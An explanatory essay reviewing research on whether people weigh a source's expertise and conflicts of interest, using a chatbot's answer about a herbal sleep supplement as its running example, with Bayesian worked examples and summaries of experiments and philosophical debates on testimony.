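# Do People Check a Source's Expertise and Conflicts of Interest Before Accepting What an AI System Says?

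## Judging a claim by its source

People learn most of what they know from others, and they could never test much of it themselves. Someone without a laboratory can't find out whether a pill harms the liver, but they can ask who is making the claim, what that source knows about livers, and what it gains if people believe it. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the propaganda research of the World Wars. The spread of chatbots has raised the question of whether people judge a machine's claims the same way.

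Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether a herbal sleep supplement is safe to take every night. The chatbot replies in a fluent paragraph that the supplement is safe for most adults at the usual dose, that studies found no effect on the liver, and that anyone on other medicines should ask a doctor. It then gives three links. The content is the claim and the reasons for it, and the source is whoever or whatever the claim comes from. A person can read the content carefully and still know nothing about the source.

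The first link leads to a page by the manufacturer's head of research, who has worked on this plant for twenty years and knows its chemistry better than almost anyone. The researcher has expertise, which is the ability to get the matter right, but also has a conflict of interest, which is a stake that gives a source a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. The second link leads to the blog of a retired schoolteacher who takes the supplement. The schoolteacher sells nothing and so has no such stake, but has no medical training or expertise either.

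The manufacturer would probably call the supplement safe on its page whether or not it was, so reading the claim there gives a person less evidence of safety than reading it in a source without a conflict of interest. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much less. The researcher may still be right about the liver, since a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false.

### Credibility, truth and reliability

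In 1953 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley defined source credibility as having two parts, a definition later researchers still use. Expertness is the extent to which the audience sees a communicator as a source of valid assertions. Trustworthiness is how confident the audience is that the communicator means to pass on the assertions he considers most valid.

Both parts of credibility are perceptions. Rieh (2009), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, argues that people judge credibility from their own experience and beliefs, so it doesn't reside in a document or a person. Two readers can therefore disagree about a page's credibility even if neither has misread it.

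Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A source's reliability is how often it is right about the kind of claim in question, and its credibility is how much people believe it. A weather forecast that is right nine days in ten is reliable even if everyone in town distrusts it, and a television doctor whom millions believe can be wrong most weeks. The difference matters because people act on advice they find credible, but the results depend on how reliable the source is. Researchers use the word reliance for acting on or adopting what an adviser says, and they call reliance well calibrated when its extent matches how often the adviser is right.

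Trustworthiness in this tradition also differs from the absence of a conflict of interest. A conflict is a fact about the source's position that should lower the audience's trust, but it can do so only if the audience knows about it.

### What is true, and whom to believe

A reader of the chatbot's paragraph can test the claim against what they already know ("what is true?") or judge its source ("whom should I believe?"). Science educators call these first-hand and second-hand evaluation. In *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information*, Bielik and Krell (2025) propose that readers also examine their own biases. This seems fair, since a reader who already likes herbal remedies will probably judge both the claim and the manufacturer more kindly.

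Sometimes the source hardly matters. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a logical proof is believable even from a known liar, and that nobody should believe a person who says aloud "I am mute". Most claims fall between these extremes, and you have to judge the source and the content together. Sperber and colleagues consider what happens when a new claim contradicts something you believe. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, you reject the claim and keep your old belief. If Gil looks about twenty-two but tells you he is twenty-nine, you correct your guess, because he is an authority on his own age and you held the guess loosely. It is harder when you trust both your own eyes and Lucy, and she tells you Gil must be over thirty. You then have to revise either your estimate of Gil's age or your estimate of Lucy.

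A speaker can try to get around the problem of trust by giving an argument. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that someone who lays out premises and a conclusion wants the audience to be persuaded by the premises, not to accept the conclusion on authority. But an argument helps a layperson less if they can't check its premises. One of the reasons in the supplement answer is that studies found no effect on the liver, and the person can't check that either, so this claim needs its own source.

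Judgements of content also affect judgements of source. Rieh notes that people tend to assume a credible message came from a credible source, and that they rely on features of the message when they know little about the source. Readers are likely to do this with a well-written paragraph that has no visible author.

### Vigilance, or belief first and doubt later

Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. These mechanisms weigh both the source and the content. The argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. Because communication is so widespread, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must filter well enough to benefit from it on average, and that vigilance must have evolved together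 with communication.

On this account, a good informant has to be both competent and benevolent, meaning willing to share what she knows. Sperber and colleagues think benevolence is the bigger problem, because other people's interests rarely match ours exactly. They think blind faith in other people's competence would do limited harm, since others are mistaken about as often as we are. Yet audiences seem to give more weight to competence. Rieh cites a meta-analysis of 114 studies in which expertise affected persuasion more than other source characteristics did, and suggests this is because expertise is easier to assess.

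Vigilance in this sense is mostly low-level and takes little effort. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where you trust strangers not to bump into you but still pay some attention to where they are going. Trusting the right person on the right topic in the right circumstances takes more effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. In one experiment they describe, participants judged faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, and their ratings of competence at 0.52. People therefore form these impressions very quickly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the impressions are accurate. Even trained observers struggle to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds.

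The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following Spinoza, holds that people accept a statement as they understand it and can only reject it afterwards. Descartes thought people could understand a statement before deciding whether to accept it. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) describes the difference in terms of memory. In the Cartesian model, people can tag a stored statement as true or false, while in the Spinozan model they tag only false statements and take the rest to be true. If the Spinozan model is right, interrupting people should make them more likely to believe false statements, but not more likely to reject true ones.

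In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990), participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and saw the signal TRUE or FALSE after each one. On some trials the experimenters distracted them while the signal was showing. In a later test, distraction had made participants more likely to remember false sentences as true. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants read crime reports containing statements marked as false and recommended prison sentences. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 when they made it look less serious. Readers who also had to watch for a digit in a stream of numbers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements made the crime look less serious, and nearly twice that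 when they made it look worse.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) defends Gilbert's believe-first view against the strong intuition that people won't believe sentences they have just been told are false. On Gilbert's view, if I tell you that every sentence on a list is false and then read you the list, you will still believe the sentences, at least at first.

Critics have mostly objected to the materials. Sperber and colleagues point out that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements were ones whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about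 the real world. It reproduced Gilbert's result for plausible statements, but the result reversed for implausible ones, with people more often mistaking true statements for false. This is hard to reconcile with the theory. As *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) explains, if people accept every statement before assessing it, plausibility can't affect that first step. *Descartes Versus Spinoza* (Street and Richardson, 2015) objects to the answer format. Participants could reply only "true" or "false", so those who were still undecided couldn't say so.

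Gilbert accepts that people examine a claim critically when circumstances call for it. Sperber and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, asking how anyone would recognise those circumstances without already being a little vigilant.

On this evidence, automatic acceptance seems real but narrow, and strongest for plausible statements that the reader has no reason to care about. The supplement answer's plausibility favours quick acceptance, but the reader has reason to care about it because it concerns their own liver. The dispute matters in practice because, if Gilbert is right, someone who learns about the manufacturer only after reading the paragraph already believes it, and may be too busy or tired to undo that belief. Even a sound judgement of a source can lose its effect over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*,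 found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but came to accept it as they gradually stopped connecting it with its source.

### Noticing a source and looking for one

People are sensitive to source information if seeing it changes what they do. Source search means looking for information about a source that nobody has put on display. People can be sensitive to source information without searching for it. For example, a diner might walk out after seeing a bad hygiene rating in a restaurant window, yet never have looked up a rating before booking.

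Much of the evidence for vigilance concerns how people respond to information about a source once they have it. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, but the children have already watched the informants or heard about them. Studies of adults often have the same design. *Down to the source!* (Gottschling, 2021) reports four experiments in which 441 people read two conflicting scientific claims and information about who had made each one. When the two sources differed in expertise or trustworthiness, readers used the difference to explain the conflict, and it affected which claim they agreed with. In the later experiments, which tracked eye movements, readers also looked longer at the source information when the sources differed in trustworthiness. These findings show that laypeople can use such information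 sensibly. But the experimenter always supplied it, so the results can't show how many readers would have looked for it themselves.

Looking into a source takes more effort than noticing it, because a person has to suspect that the source matters and then spend time on it without knowing whether the search will help. People who worry about a source may still not check it. Wei and Shang (2026), in *Beyond checking*, a review of research on students who use AI, separate awareness of risk from the act of checking. They cite interviews with 12 people who knew a lot about AI and still checked only selectively, depending on the stakes, the effort and how well they knew the subject. Checking doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In another study they describe, 7 of 15 students checked but still failed a task containing a plausible falsehood from a chatbot, though the sample is too small to establish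 a general failure rate.

### When the claim comes from an AI system

The chatbot in the example runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and that produces its answers by making such predictions. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that offers it to users, and may give it instructions that users never see. The developer and deployer can be the same company or different ones. For example, a pharmacy chain might use another company's model for the chatbot on its website and instruct it to recommend the chain's own brand. An overseer is a person whose job is to review, approve or correct the system's outputs, such as a pharmacist who reads the answers before customers do.

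A reader deciding whom to believe could therefore be judging the model, the two companies or the people who wrote the linked pages, since all of them had some part in the paragraph. The usual cues may also mislead. When a person gives a fluent, expert-sounding explanation, that is some evidence that they have studied the subject, but Wei and Shang warn that a language model can produce the fluency without the grounds that people would normally have for it.

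How well people judge a claim by its source depends first on whether they look for information about the source, and whether they do so before or after taking in the claim. It also depends on whether what they find changes what they believe, and by about the right amount. Researchers have studied these questions for human sources for decades. For AI systems, the direct evidence is mostly from 2025 and 2026, and it has to cover both ordinary users and overseers, whom organisations appoint on the assumption that they will check.

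## How much expertise and interests should change a belief

### A claim as evidence

You can treat a claim the way a doctor treats a test result to work out how much less it should count from the manufacturer than from someone with nothing to sell. A positive test is good evidence of a disease if sick people usually test positive and healthy people rarely do. Similarly, a claim is good evidence if the source would probably make it when it's true and probably wouldn't when it's false.

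Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before hearing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would make the claim if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the source would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more the source's statement should increase belief in the claim.

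A reader's opinion of a source affects their updated belief only through the likelihood ratio. The starting odds depend on what the reader already believes, so two people who agree completely about a source can still disagree after hearing it. If the ratio is 9, someone who started at a probability of 0.5 ends at 0.9, and someone who started at 0.1 ends at 0.5.

### Three models of a source

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a model of how sources behave. In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed one in which sources differ only in reliability. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, explain that in this model a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable source's report is no better than a coin flip. The listener doesn't know which kind of source she is hearing, so she assigns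 a probability to its being reliable. If that probability is 0.8, the source has a 0.9 chance of making a claim if the claim is true (0.8 for the reliable case, plus half of the remaining 0.2) and a 0.1 chance if the claim is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.

This model suits a listener who knows very little about a source. But it combines ignorance and dishonesty into one number, and it can't represent a source that misleads, because the worst source it allows is merely useless.

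*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models a source by its expertise and trustworthiness. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but may recommend the wrong kind because she has surplus stock to sell. In the model by Harris and colleagues, an expert has accurate beliefs and a non-expert has random ones, while a trustworthy source says what it believes and an untrustworthy one says the opposite. A listener who is sure that a source is a well-informed liar should therefore believe the reverse of what it says. In two experiments by Harris and colleagues, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings broadly fitted the model.

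Neither model accounts for which side a source is on. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) shows why this matters with a thought experiment. A politician who keeps defending policies of their own party that you know were disastrous will obviously also praise one that you know was a success. But under the earlier models, a source that has been wrong so often should be wrong again, or at best be guessing. Like the politician, the supplement manufacturer favors its own side. It says "safe" about safe and unsafe products alike, rather than saying the opposite of the truth or answering at random.

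Young and de-Wit therefore replaced trustworthiness with bias. In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth and an impartial non-expert testifies at random. A biased source says whatever favours its side, regardless of the truth or its own expertise. Bias direction is whether that side favours or opposes the claim. Bias intensity ranges from 0 to 1, and you can read it as the probability that the source's side determines what it says. A source that is biased in this sense may still be honest. The manufacturer's head of research, for example, may sincerely believe in the plant after twenty years of reading mostly favourable studies.

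Suppose a reader thinks the supplement is as likely to be safe as not, so the prior (the probability before hearing the claim) is 0.5. The reader also thinks the source has a 0.8 chance of being an expert. The source then says the supplement is safe.

| Source | Chance of the claim if true | Chance of the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
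| Biased towards the claim, intensity 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Biased against the claim, intensity 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Wholly biased towards the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

An even chance that the source is biased towards the claim removes most of the claim's weight as evidence, because the source's chance of making the claim when it is false rises from 0.10 to 0.55. More surprisingly, the third row shows that a claim made against the source's bias counts for as much as one from an impartial source. If a company that makes a competing sleeping pill says the supplement is safe, the reader can infer that bias didn't determine what it said, because bias would have led it to say the opposite.

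If the reader is sure that the retired schoolteacher from the chatbot's second link is only guessing about livers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's belief stays at 0.5. The half-biased expert moves it to 0.63. A conflict of interest is a reason to discount an expert, but the discounted expert can still be more informative than an impartial person who knows nothing about the subject.

The model cannot account for claims that are evidence for their opposite, as a liar's can be in the model of Harris and colleagues, because its ratio never falls below 1. It also assumes that a biased source ignores the facts entirely, but a real company might exaggerate a small benefit without denying a known danger.

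### When checking a source pays

Readers can use the same arithmetic to work out when looking into a source is worth the time. Suppose the reader knows that the source is equally likely to be impartial or wholly biased towards the claim. The sums are the same as for a bias intensity of 0.5, so after hearing the claim the reader believes it with probability 0.63. Taking the supplement is worth +3 if the claim is true and −7 if it is false, and not taking it is worth 0. The expected gain from taking it exceeds the expected loss only if the claim's probability is above 0.7, so at 0.63 the reader should not take it.

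Now suppose the reader can find out whether the source is biased or impartial. If it is biased, belief falls back to 0.5 and the reader still leaves the supplement alone. If it is impartial, belief rises to 0.90 and taking the supplement is worth 0.90 × 3 − 0.10 × 7 = 2 on average. A biased source was certain to call the supplement safe, while an impartial one had only an even chance of doing so. Now that the source has called it safe, the chance that the source is impartial has dropped from one in two to one in three. The check is therefore worth a third of 2, or 0.67. Checking is worthwhile if the time and trouble it takes amount to less than that.

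If the reader had checked the source before hearing its claim, the check would have been worth only 0.50, because there was a one in four chance that the source would call the supplement unsafe and the reader would have avoided it anyway.

What the reader checks matters a great deal in this example. If they look up only the source's expertise and learn that it is certainly an expert, their belief rises from 0.63 to 0.67. That is still below 0.7, so they don't take the supplement, and they don't take it if they learn that the source isn't an expert either. Checking expertise alone is therefore worth nothing here, while checking both expertise and bias is worth 0.80, only a little more than checking bias alone. The result could easily be the reverse with other numbers. If the reader had been sure that the source was impartial but unsure whether it knew anything, only expertise would have been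 worth looking up.

Checking a source is useful only if some possible result would change what the reader does. If the loss from a mistake is 3 or less, the reader might as well take the supplement even on the word of a wholly biased source. If the loss is 27 or more, they shouldn't take it even on the word of an impartial one. Checking is worthwhile only between these limits, and it is most useful when the loss is about 5, where, without a check, taking the supplement and not taking it are closest to equally good. Higher stakes therefore don't always make checking more worthwhile, because when the loss is very large, the reader needs better evidence than this source could give even if it were impartial.

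All of this assumes that a check shows conclusively whether the source is an expert and whether it has a conflict of interest. A search that might miss the conflict or turn up a misleading biography is less useful.

### Testing the bias-and-expertise model

These calculations are about what people should believe. Young and de‐Wit ran two online studies with British participants to find out what people do. In Study 1, 145 people read short dialogues set in an imaginary Western democracy. A character called Anne says she has no idea whether a new government policy is good or bad. James tells her he has heard that it will be really beneficial or really damaging, and names his source. The source is either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and normally supports the Government, the Opposition, or neither. Participants had already rated each source's expertise and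 the strength and direction of its bias. After each dialogue, they said what Anne should now think of the policy.

Young and de-Wit put each participant's ratings into the model and compared its output with the participant's answers, without adjusting anything to improve the fit. The model explained 95% of the variance in the average answers across the twelve conditions, compared with roughly 80 to 90% in earlier tests of the trustworthiness-and-expertise model. Every predicted average was within 10 points of the actual average on a 100-point scale. Participants also found sources more persuasive when they spoke against their own side. The two older models can't explain this because they don't take into account what the source was likely to want.

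The 95% figure describes averages, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers. For single answers, the correlation between prediction and response was 0.61, or about 37% of the variance. Expertise also had a slightly but consistently larger effect on people than the model predicted, and neutrality a slightly smaller one. Young and de-Wit had excluded 68 people for failing memory checks about who had said what, so the sample was unusually attentive, but putting most of them back lowered the correlation for single answers only to 0.54.

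Study 2, which Young and de-Wit preregistered (they published the plan before collecting data), also tested whether people judge a source by its claims. Each of the 724 participants followed one conversation in which Jen tells Rob what a group of neutral experts found about a tax policy. Jen then shows Rob the front page of a newspaper he has never heard of, which calls the policy either an economic miracle or an economic disaster. Participants judged what Rob should now think of the newspaper, and then how much he should believe its next headline, about a crime policy he had no other evidence on.

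The model predicted fairly well which way people thought the newspaper leaned (a correlation of 0.58) and how far they believed the second headline (0.51). It did much worse at predicting how expert (0.38) and how biased (0.16) they thought the newspaper was. It also predicted that how well the evidence had supported the first headline would affect how persuasive the second one was, but this made no significant difference. A newspaper that had criticised one policy and then praised the other, or the reverse, was even more persuasive than the model predicted. People seem to be good at working out which side a source is on, but less good at judging how much that should count. Young and de-Wit suggest that the amount of bias, apart from its direction, is unintuitive to rate.

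The biggest limit of both studies is their third-person task. Participants said what Anne or Rob ought to believe about invented policies in an invented country. Young and de-Wit chose this design to keep party loyalty from affecting the answers and to fix the starting beliefs, which is sensible for a first test. But knowing how much a stranger should discount a partisan source's claim is different from discounting a claim you would like to be true. Participants also did not have to find out who the source was.

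### What a claim reveals about its source

When a trusted source makes an unlikely claim, as Lucy did about Gil's age, you should revise your view of both the claim and the source under Bayes' rule. In the single-reliability model, suppose a source you consider reliable with probability 0.8 makes a claim you had given a probability of only 0.1. Your belief in the claim should rise to 0.5, and the probability that the source is reliable should fall to 0.44. It falls because a reliable source would have made the claim only if it were true, which you thought unlikely, while an unreliable source had an even chance of making it either way. A claim you already thought likely raises the probability that the source is reliable.

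What a source says can also change how reliable people think it is. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of various sources from 0 to 10, before and after each source made a claim. One source, Michael, was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and said that one of the best remedies for a severe cough was either plenty to drink or valium. On average, unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.12 points and expected ones raised them by 0.45. In a replication with 79 people, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.51. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, and the data were inconclusive about whether there was a real fall.

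Better evidence comes from a third experiment with 416 people, in which Collins and colleagues never mentioned reliability. Participants read that Michael had told someone about the cough remedy and later told the same person that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the Fluentem claim, and their ratings were 0.64 points higher when Michael's first claim was expected than when it was unexpected. So people adjusted their view of the source without prompting and applied it to a new subject.

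The same series of experiments tested whether people ever treat a claim as evidence for its opposite. A model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a rival to Bovens and Hartmann's, allows for this. Participants rated how convincing a claim was on a ten-point scale, first with no source and then with an unreliable one. The unreliable source lowered the rating by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another, which Collins and colleagues take as support for Olsson and Angere. But participants may have imagined an ordinary, fairly sensible person behind the unsourced claim. Learning that the source was a drug addict would then lower the rating even if they thought his word was no evidence either way.

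The experiments also can't separate the effects of expertise and interests. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) list the materials in an earlier conference paper with the same title. The sources include an oven salesperson on commission, who has a financial interest, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who lacks expertise.

Judging sources by their claims is reasonable, but if your starting belief is wrong, an honest expert who corrects you will look unreliable, and you will discount the next correction too. Collins and colleagues think this may help to drive political polarisation, since people on each side mark down whoever disagrees with them. Their participants marked down sources for claims they found surprising but didn't know to be false. A source that tells you what you already think also gains credibility without anyone having checked it.

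Other sources can correct this. Suppose a second independent, equally credible source makes the same unlikely claim in the example above. Belief in the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the first source's standing recovers from 0.44 to 0.8. Madsen and colleagues found this fall and recovery in their participants' judgements. Participants lowered their estimates again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as having all attended the same poor school. Three pages that call the supplement safe are much weaker evidence if they all rely on the manufacturer.

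### Whether a hearer must check at all

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer has to weigh up the source at all before she can be justified in believing what someone tells her.

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker rejects the idea that hearers may presume a speaker trustworthy without evidence unless there are special reasons for doubt. She calls this "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". On her view, a speaker is trustworthy on a given occasion if she is both sincere and competent, where competent means that if she sincerely said this thing, it would be true. Hearers need grounds for believing both. Fricker asks them to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, mostly without thinking about it, rather than to run background checks. While they monitor, hearers can assume sincerity by default. They can also assume competence, but only on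 everyday matters such as the speaker's name or what the speaker had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, which surely include the effect of a herb on the liver, hearers need to know something about this speaker's abilities.

C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge take the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Coady's main argument is that nobody could collect the evidence the critics demand. To establish that people generally tell the truth, you would have to check Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, until you either went in a circle or kept adding witnesses forever. People also don't have time to verify much history or medicine first-hand. Coady concludes that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, like perception or memory.

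Burge holds that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The person doesn't need to be able to explain or defend this entitlement, just as you don't need a theory of vision to trust your eyes. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) explains that, for Burge, the entitlement depends on testimony being reliable in normal conditions, and that it persists in abnormal conditions if the hearer has no reason to suspect them. Burge argues for the entitlement on the grounds that intelligible speech is itself a sign of a rational source. Graham accepts the entitlement but doubts this argument, and thinks that people's reliability may depend on contingent facts about social life. If Graham is right, the entitlement doesn't automatically extend to sources outside that social life, so we would need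 a separate argument for accepting the intelligible sentences a program produces.

Fricker has a good answer to Coady. She agrees that nobody can prove from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, since everyone learned language as a child by simply trusting adults. But she thinks a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion, and can use everything they already know to get it.

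A harder objection to Fricker is that monitoring may not achieve anything. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, cites a meta-analysis in which people distinguished lies from truths with an accuracy within a few points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. People also tend to judge most statements true, so they score better when most speakers are honest, but in those conditions they would do well by believing everybody. Herbert compares the hearer to someone who wants mostly red marbles from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue, and who can get them by drawing blindfolded. Herbert argues that social pressure keeps most speakers honest, so monitoring is redundant if all that matters is that a way of forming beliefs is usually right.

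The default view's worst problem is gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case by Jennifer Lackey in which you see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English, and read in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to think this is false, but also none to think that aliens write true things in notebooks, or even that their words mean what yours do. Believing it would be irrational, yet the default view seems to permit it. An anonymous post on an unfamiliar website raises the same problem in a more ordinary setting. Some defenders of the default view reply that the hearer must also stay alert for warning signs. Fricker responds, and this seems right, that a right to trust without checking isn't worth much if the hearer must keep looking for reasons not to trust.

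Herbert's objection is strong against monitoring a speaker's face and tone of voice. It is weaker against looking up who pays them, which takes no skill at spotting liars, and Herbert grants that the lie-detection studies test only judgements from observable behaviour. The marble jar example also depends on the speaker coming from a mostly honest population. A company describing its own product may not come from one, and an honest speaker can still be mistaken about livers.

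Herbert is also asking what it takes to know something, whereas a person deciding whether to swallow a pill has to consider what happens if this particular claim is false. If acting on a true claim gains 3 and acting on a false one loses 7, a source that is right nine times in ten is reliable enough to act on. If the loss is 30, it isn't, even if trusting is a reliable habit overall. Near the end of her paper, Fricker similarly says that the more it matters whether a claim is true, the less ready we are to accept it without checking the speaker's credentials.

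## Whether people look up the source before the content

To find out whether people look for a source, an experimenter has to hide it first. Psychologists who study decisions do this with an information board, a table of covered cells on cards or a screen. Participants uncover the cells one at a time, and the experimenter records which ones they choose and in what order. But on a standard board, the experimenter tells participants at the start how reliable each source is, so they don't have to look up its reliability.

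Aßmann (2023), in *Modification of the information board paradigm*, changed the board so that it also hid facts about the sources. In the first trial, which she published with four colleagues in 2021, 29 students at the University of Erfurt searched boards made of cards in a laboratory. Each board had a question about health or education and four sources. Students could open as many cards as they liked to see each source's expertise on the topic, any conflicts of interest, and its arguments for or against.

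Participants mostly started with a source's expertise, rather than what it stood to gain, and then went on to the arguments. Overall, they opened more arguments than facts about sources. So people do look for source information that isn't already displayed, at least when there is a card for it. A reader of the supplement answer who searched in this order would first learn that the manufacturer's head of research has studied the plant for twenty years, which is true but makes the page look more trustworthy than it is.

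### How strong the preference for expertise is

Aßmann followed up the small sample of 29 students with an online study of 299 adults from Germany. One board was about whether health insurance should pay for homeopathic remedies, and another was about whether homeopathy works only through the placebo effect. Each board had twelve covered cells, with rows for Persons A to D and columns for expertise, arguments for and arguments against. Aßmann shuffled the rows and columns because Western readers tend to start at the top left.

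On the insurance board, 40% of participants opened an expertise cell first, and on the placebo board, 46% did. Random clicking would have led a third of them to do so. Both differences from chance are statistically significant, though the one on the insurance board is small. Expertise was the most common single first choice, but most people on both boards started with an argument.

Aßmann suggests that participants chose expertise more often on the placebo board because its sources differed more. They were physicians and patients, while the sources on the insurance board were journalists and representatives of institutions. This can't explain the first click on a board, because participants hadn't yet seen who the four people were. Perhaps the question about the placebo effect sounded more like one for a doctor.

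Aßmann had expected participants to look up all four people's expertise and then read only what the two experts said, which would have meant opening eight cells. Instead they opened about 94% of the board, and 80% of them opened every cell. This shows that most people weren't using what they learned about the sources to decide what to read. Still, her title for the article, "You ask the experts – but then you don't listen to them", seems a little harsh, because someone can read a patient's argument without giving it as much weight as a physician's.

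People behaved differently when they couldn't read everything. In another of Aßmann's experiments, 201 people imagined coming across a newspaper debate on homeopathy behind a paywall. They could see who the four speakers were but could read only one argument, and they favoured the physicians' arguments. People who intended to take homeopathic remedies in future were more likely than others to pick a patient's argument. Whether an argument was for or against homeopathy didn't affect their choice. Because the speakers' roles were already shown, this experiment tests whether people use source information, not whether they look for it.

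The two homeopathy studies had no cells for conflicts of interest. Aßmann left out motives because they make sources harder to rank. People can reasonably disagree about whether to prefer a source that knows more or one that has less to gain. She notes that physicians and pharmacists may earn money from homeopathy and that experts may work for lobbying organisations. One of the two "experts" on the insurance board was the German Central Association for Homeopathy, so anyone who opened that cell learned about the source's stake in homeopathy as well as its expertise. Affiliations often reveal both expertise and interests outside the laboratory too. Only the 29 students could choose between looking up expertise and looking up interests, and they are very weak evidence for how people search for conflicts of interest.

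### Choosing whom to hear from

An experiment can also show people the sources but hide their content. Tovissodé, Justwan and Baumgaertner (2026), in *Patterns between evidence seeking behaviors, reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, did this with an invented nasal spray that its manufacturer said would protect against COVID-19. They recruited 2,951 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 2,909 who looked at any evidence. Participants saw twelve questions, such as "What does the CDC say about the effectiveness of the nasal spray?" (the CDC is the main US public health agency), and saw answers only to the ones they selected. They could then go back twice to select more.

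Four of the questions asked for figures from a company that had offered the spray to its employees. Of the employees who used it, 126 caught COVID-19 and 84 did not. Of those who didn't use it, 352 caught it and 88 did not. The infection rate was 60% among users and 80% among non-users, which suggests that the spray works. You need the figures for both groups to see this, because 60% on its own looks like failure. The other eight questions were about the manufacturer's name, its account of how the spray works, the CDC, the drug regulator, American doctors, clinical trials, animal studies and public health authorities in India.

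Tovissodé and colleagues sorted the participants into five groups by what they had selected.

| Share of participants | Employee figures | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Mostly all four | Selective, with less interest in the manufacturer's name, animal studies and Indian authorities |
| 25% | Mostly only those for employees who used the spray | Selective, much like the largest group |
| 21% | All or nearly all | Nearly everything |
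| 3% | Mostly only those for employees who used the spray | More than the 25% group, including Indian authorities |
| 3% | Mostly just the number of users who stayed well | Little interest in clinical trials, animal studies or Indian authorities |

The two largest groups wanted to hear from mostly the same outside sources but differed in whether they asked about the employees who hadn't used the spray. In the group that mostly skipped those figures, 73% decided that the spray didn't reduce infections, compared with 51% in the largest group. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer, were more likely to ask for all four figures. Some of the gap in conclusions comes from the method, because the grouping gave more weight to selections that helped predict a person's verdict. Still, a person can be selective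 about sources and misread the content.

This experiment can't show whether people look at the source before the content. Participants ticked everything they wanted at once, and only a quarter of those who could have asked for more did so. The tool recorded these rounds, but not the order of choices within them. The largest group's lack of interest in the manufacturer's name also doesn't mean that they ignored its conflict of interest. Everyone had already read in the introduction that the claim came from the manufacturer, and anyone can work out that a manufacturer wants to sell its spray. The manufacturer was a fairly new Canadian company, so its name wouldn't have helped much. A question about who had paid for the clinical trials would have been a better test, but it wasn't among the twelve.

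### Searching on the open web

On the web, people have to look up information about a source themselves. Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010), in *Trust Online*, surveyed 1,060 first-year students at an American university and watched 102 of them look things up. Many relied on the search engine to decide which sites to trust, and more than a quarter mentioned choosing a site because it was the first result. Only about 10% mentioned a site's author or the author's credentials while they worked, and screen recordings showed that none of these students then checked who the author was.

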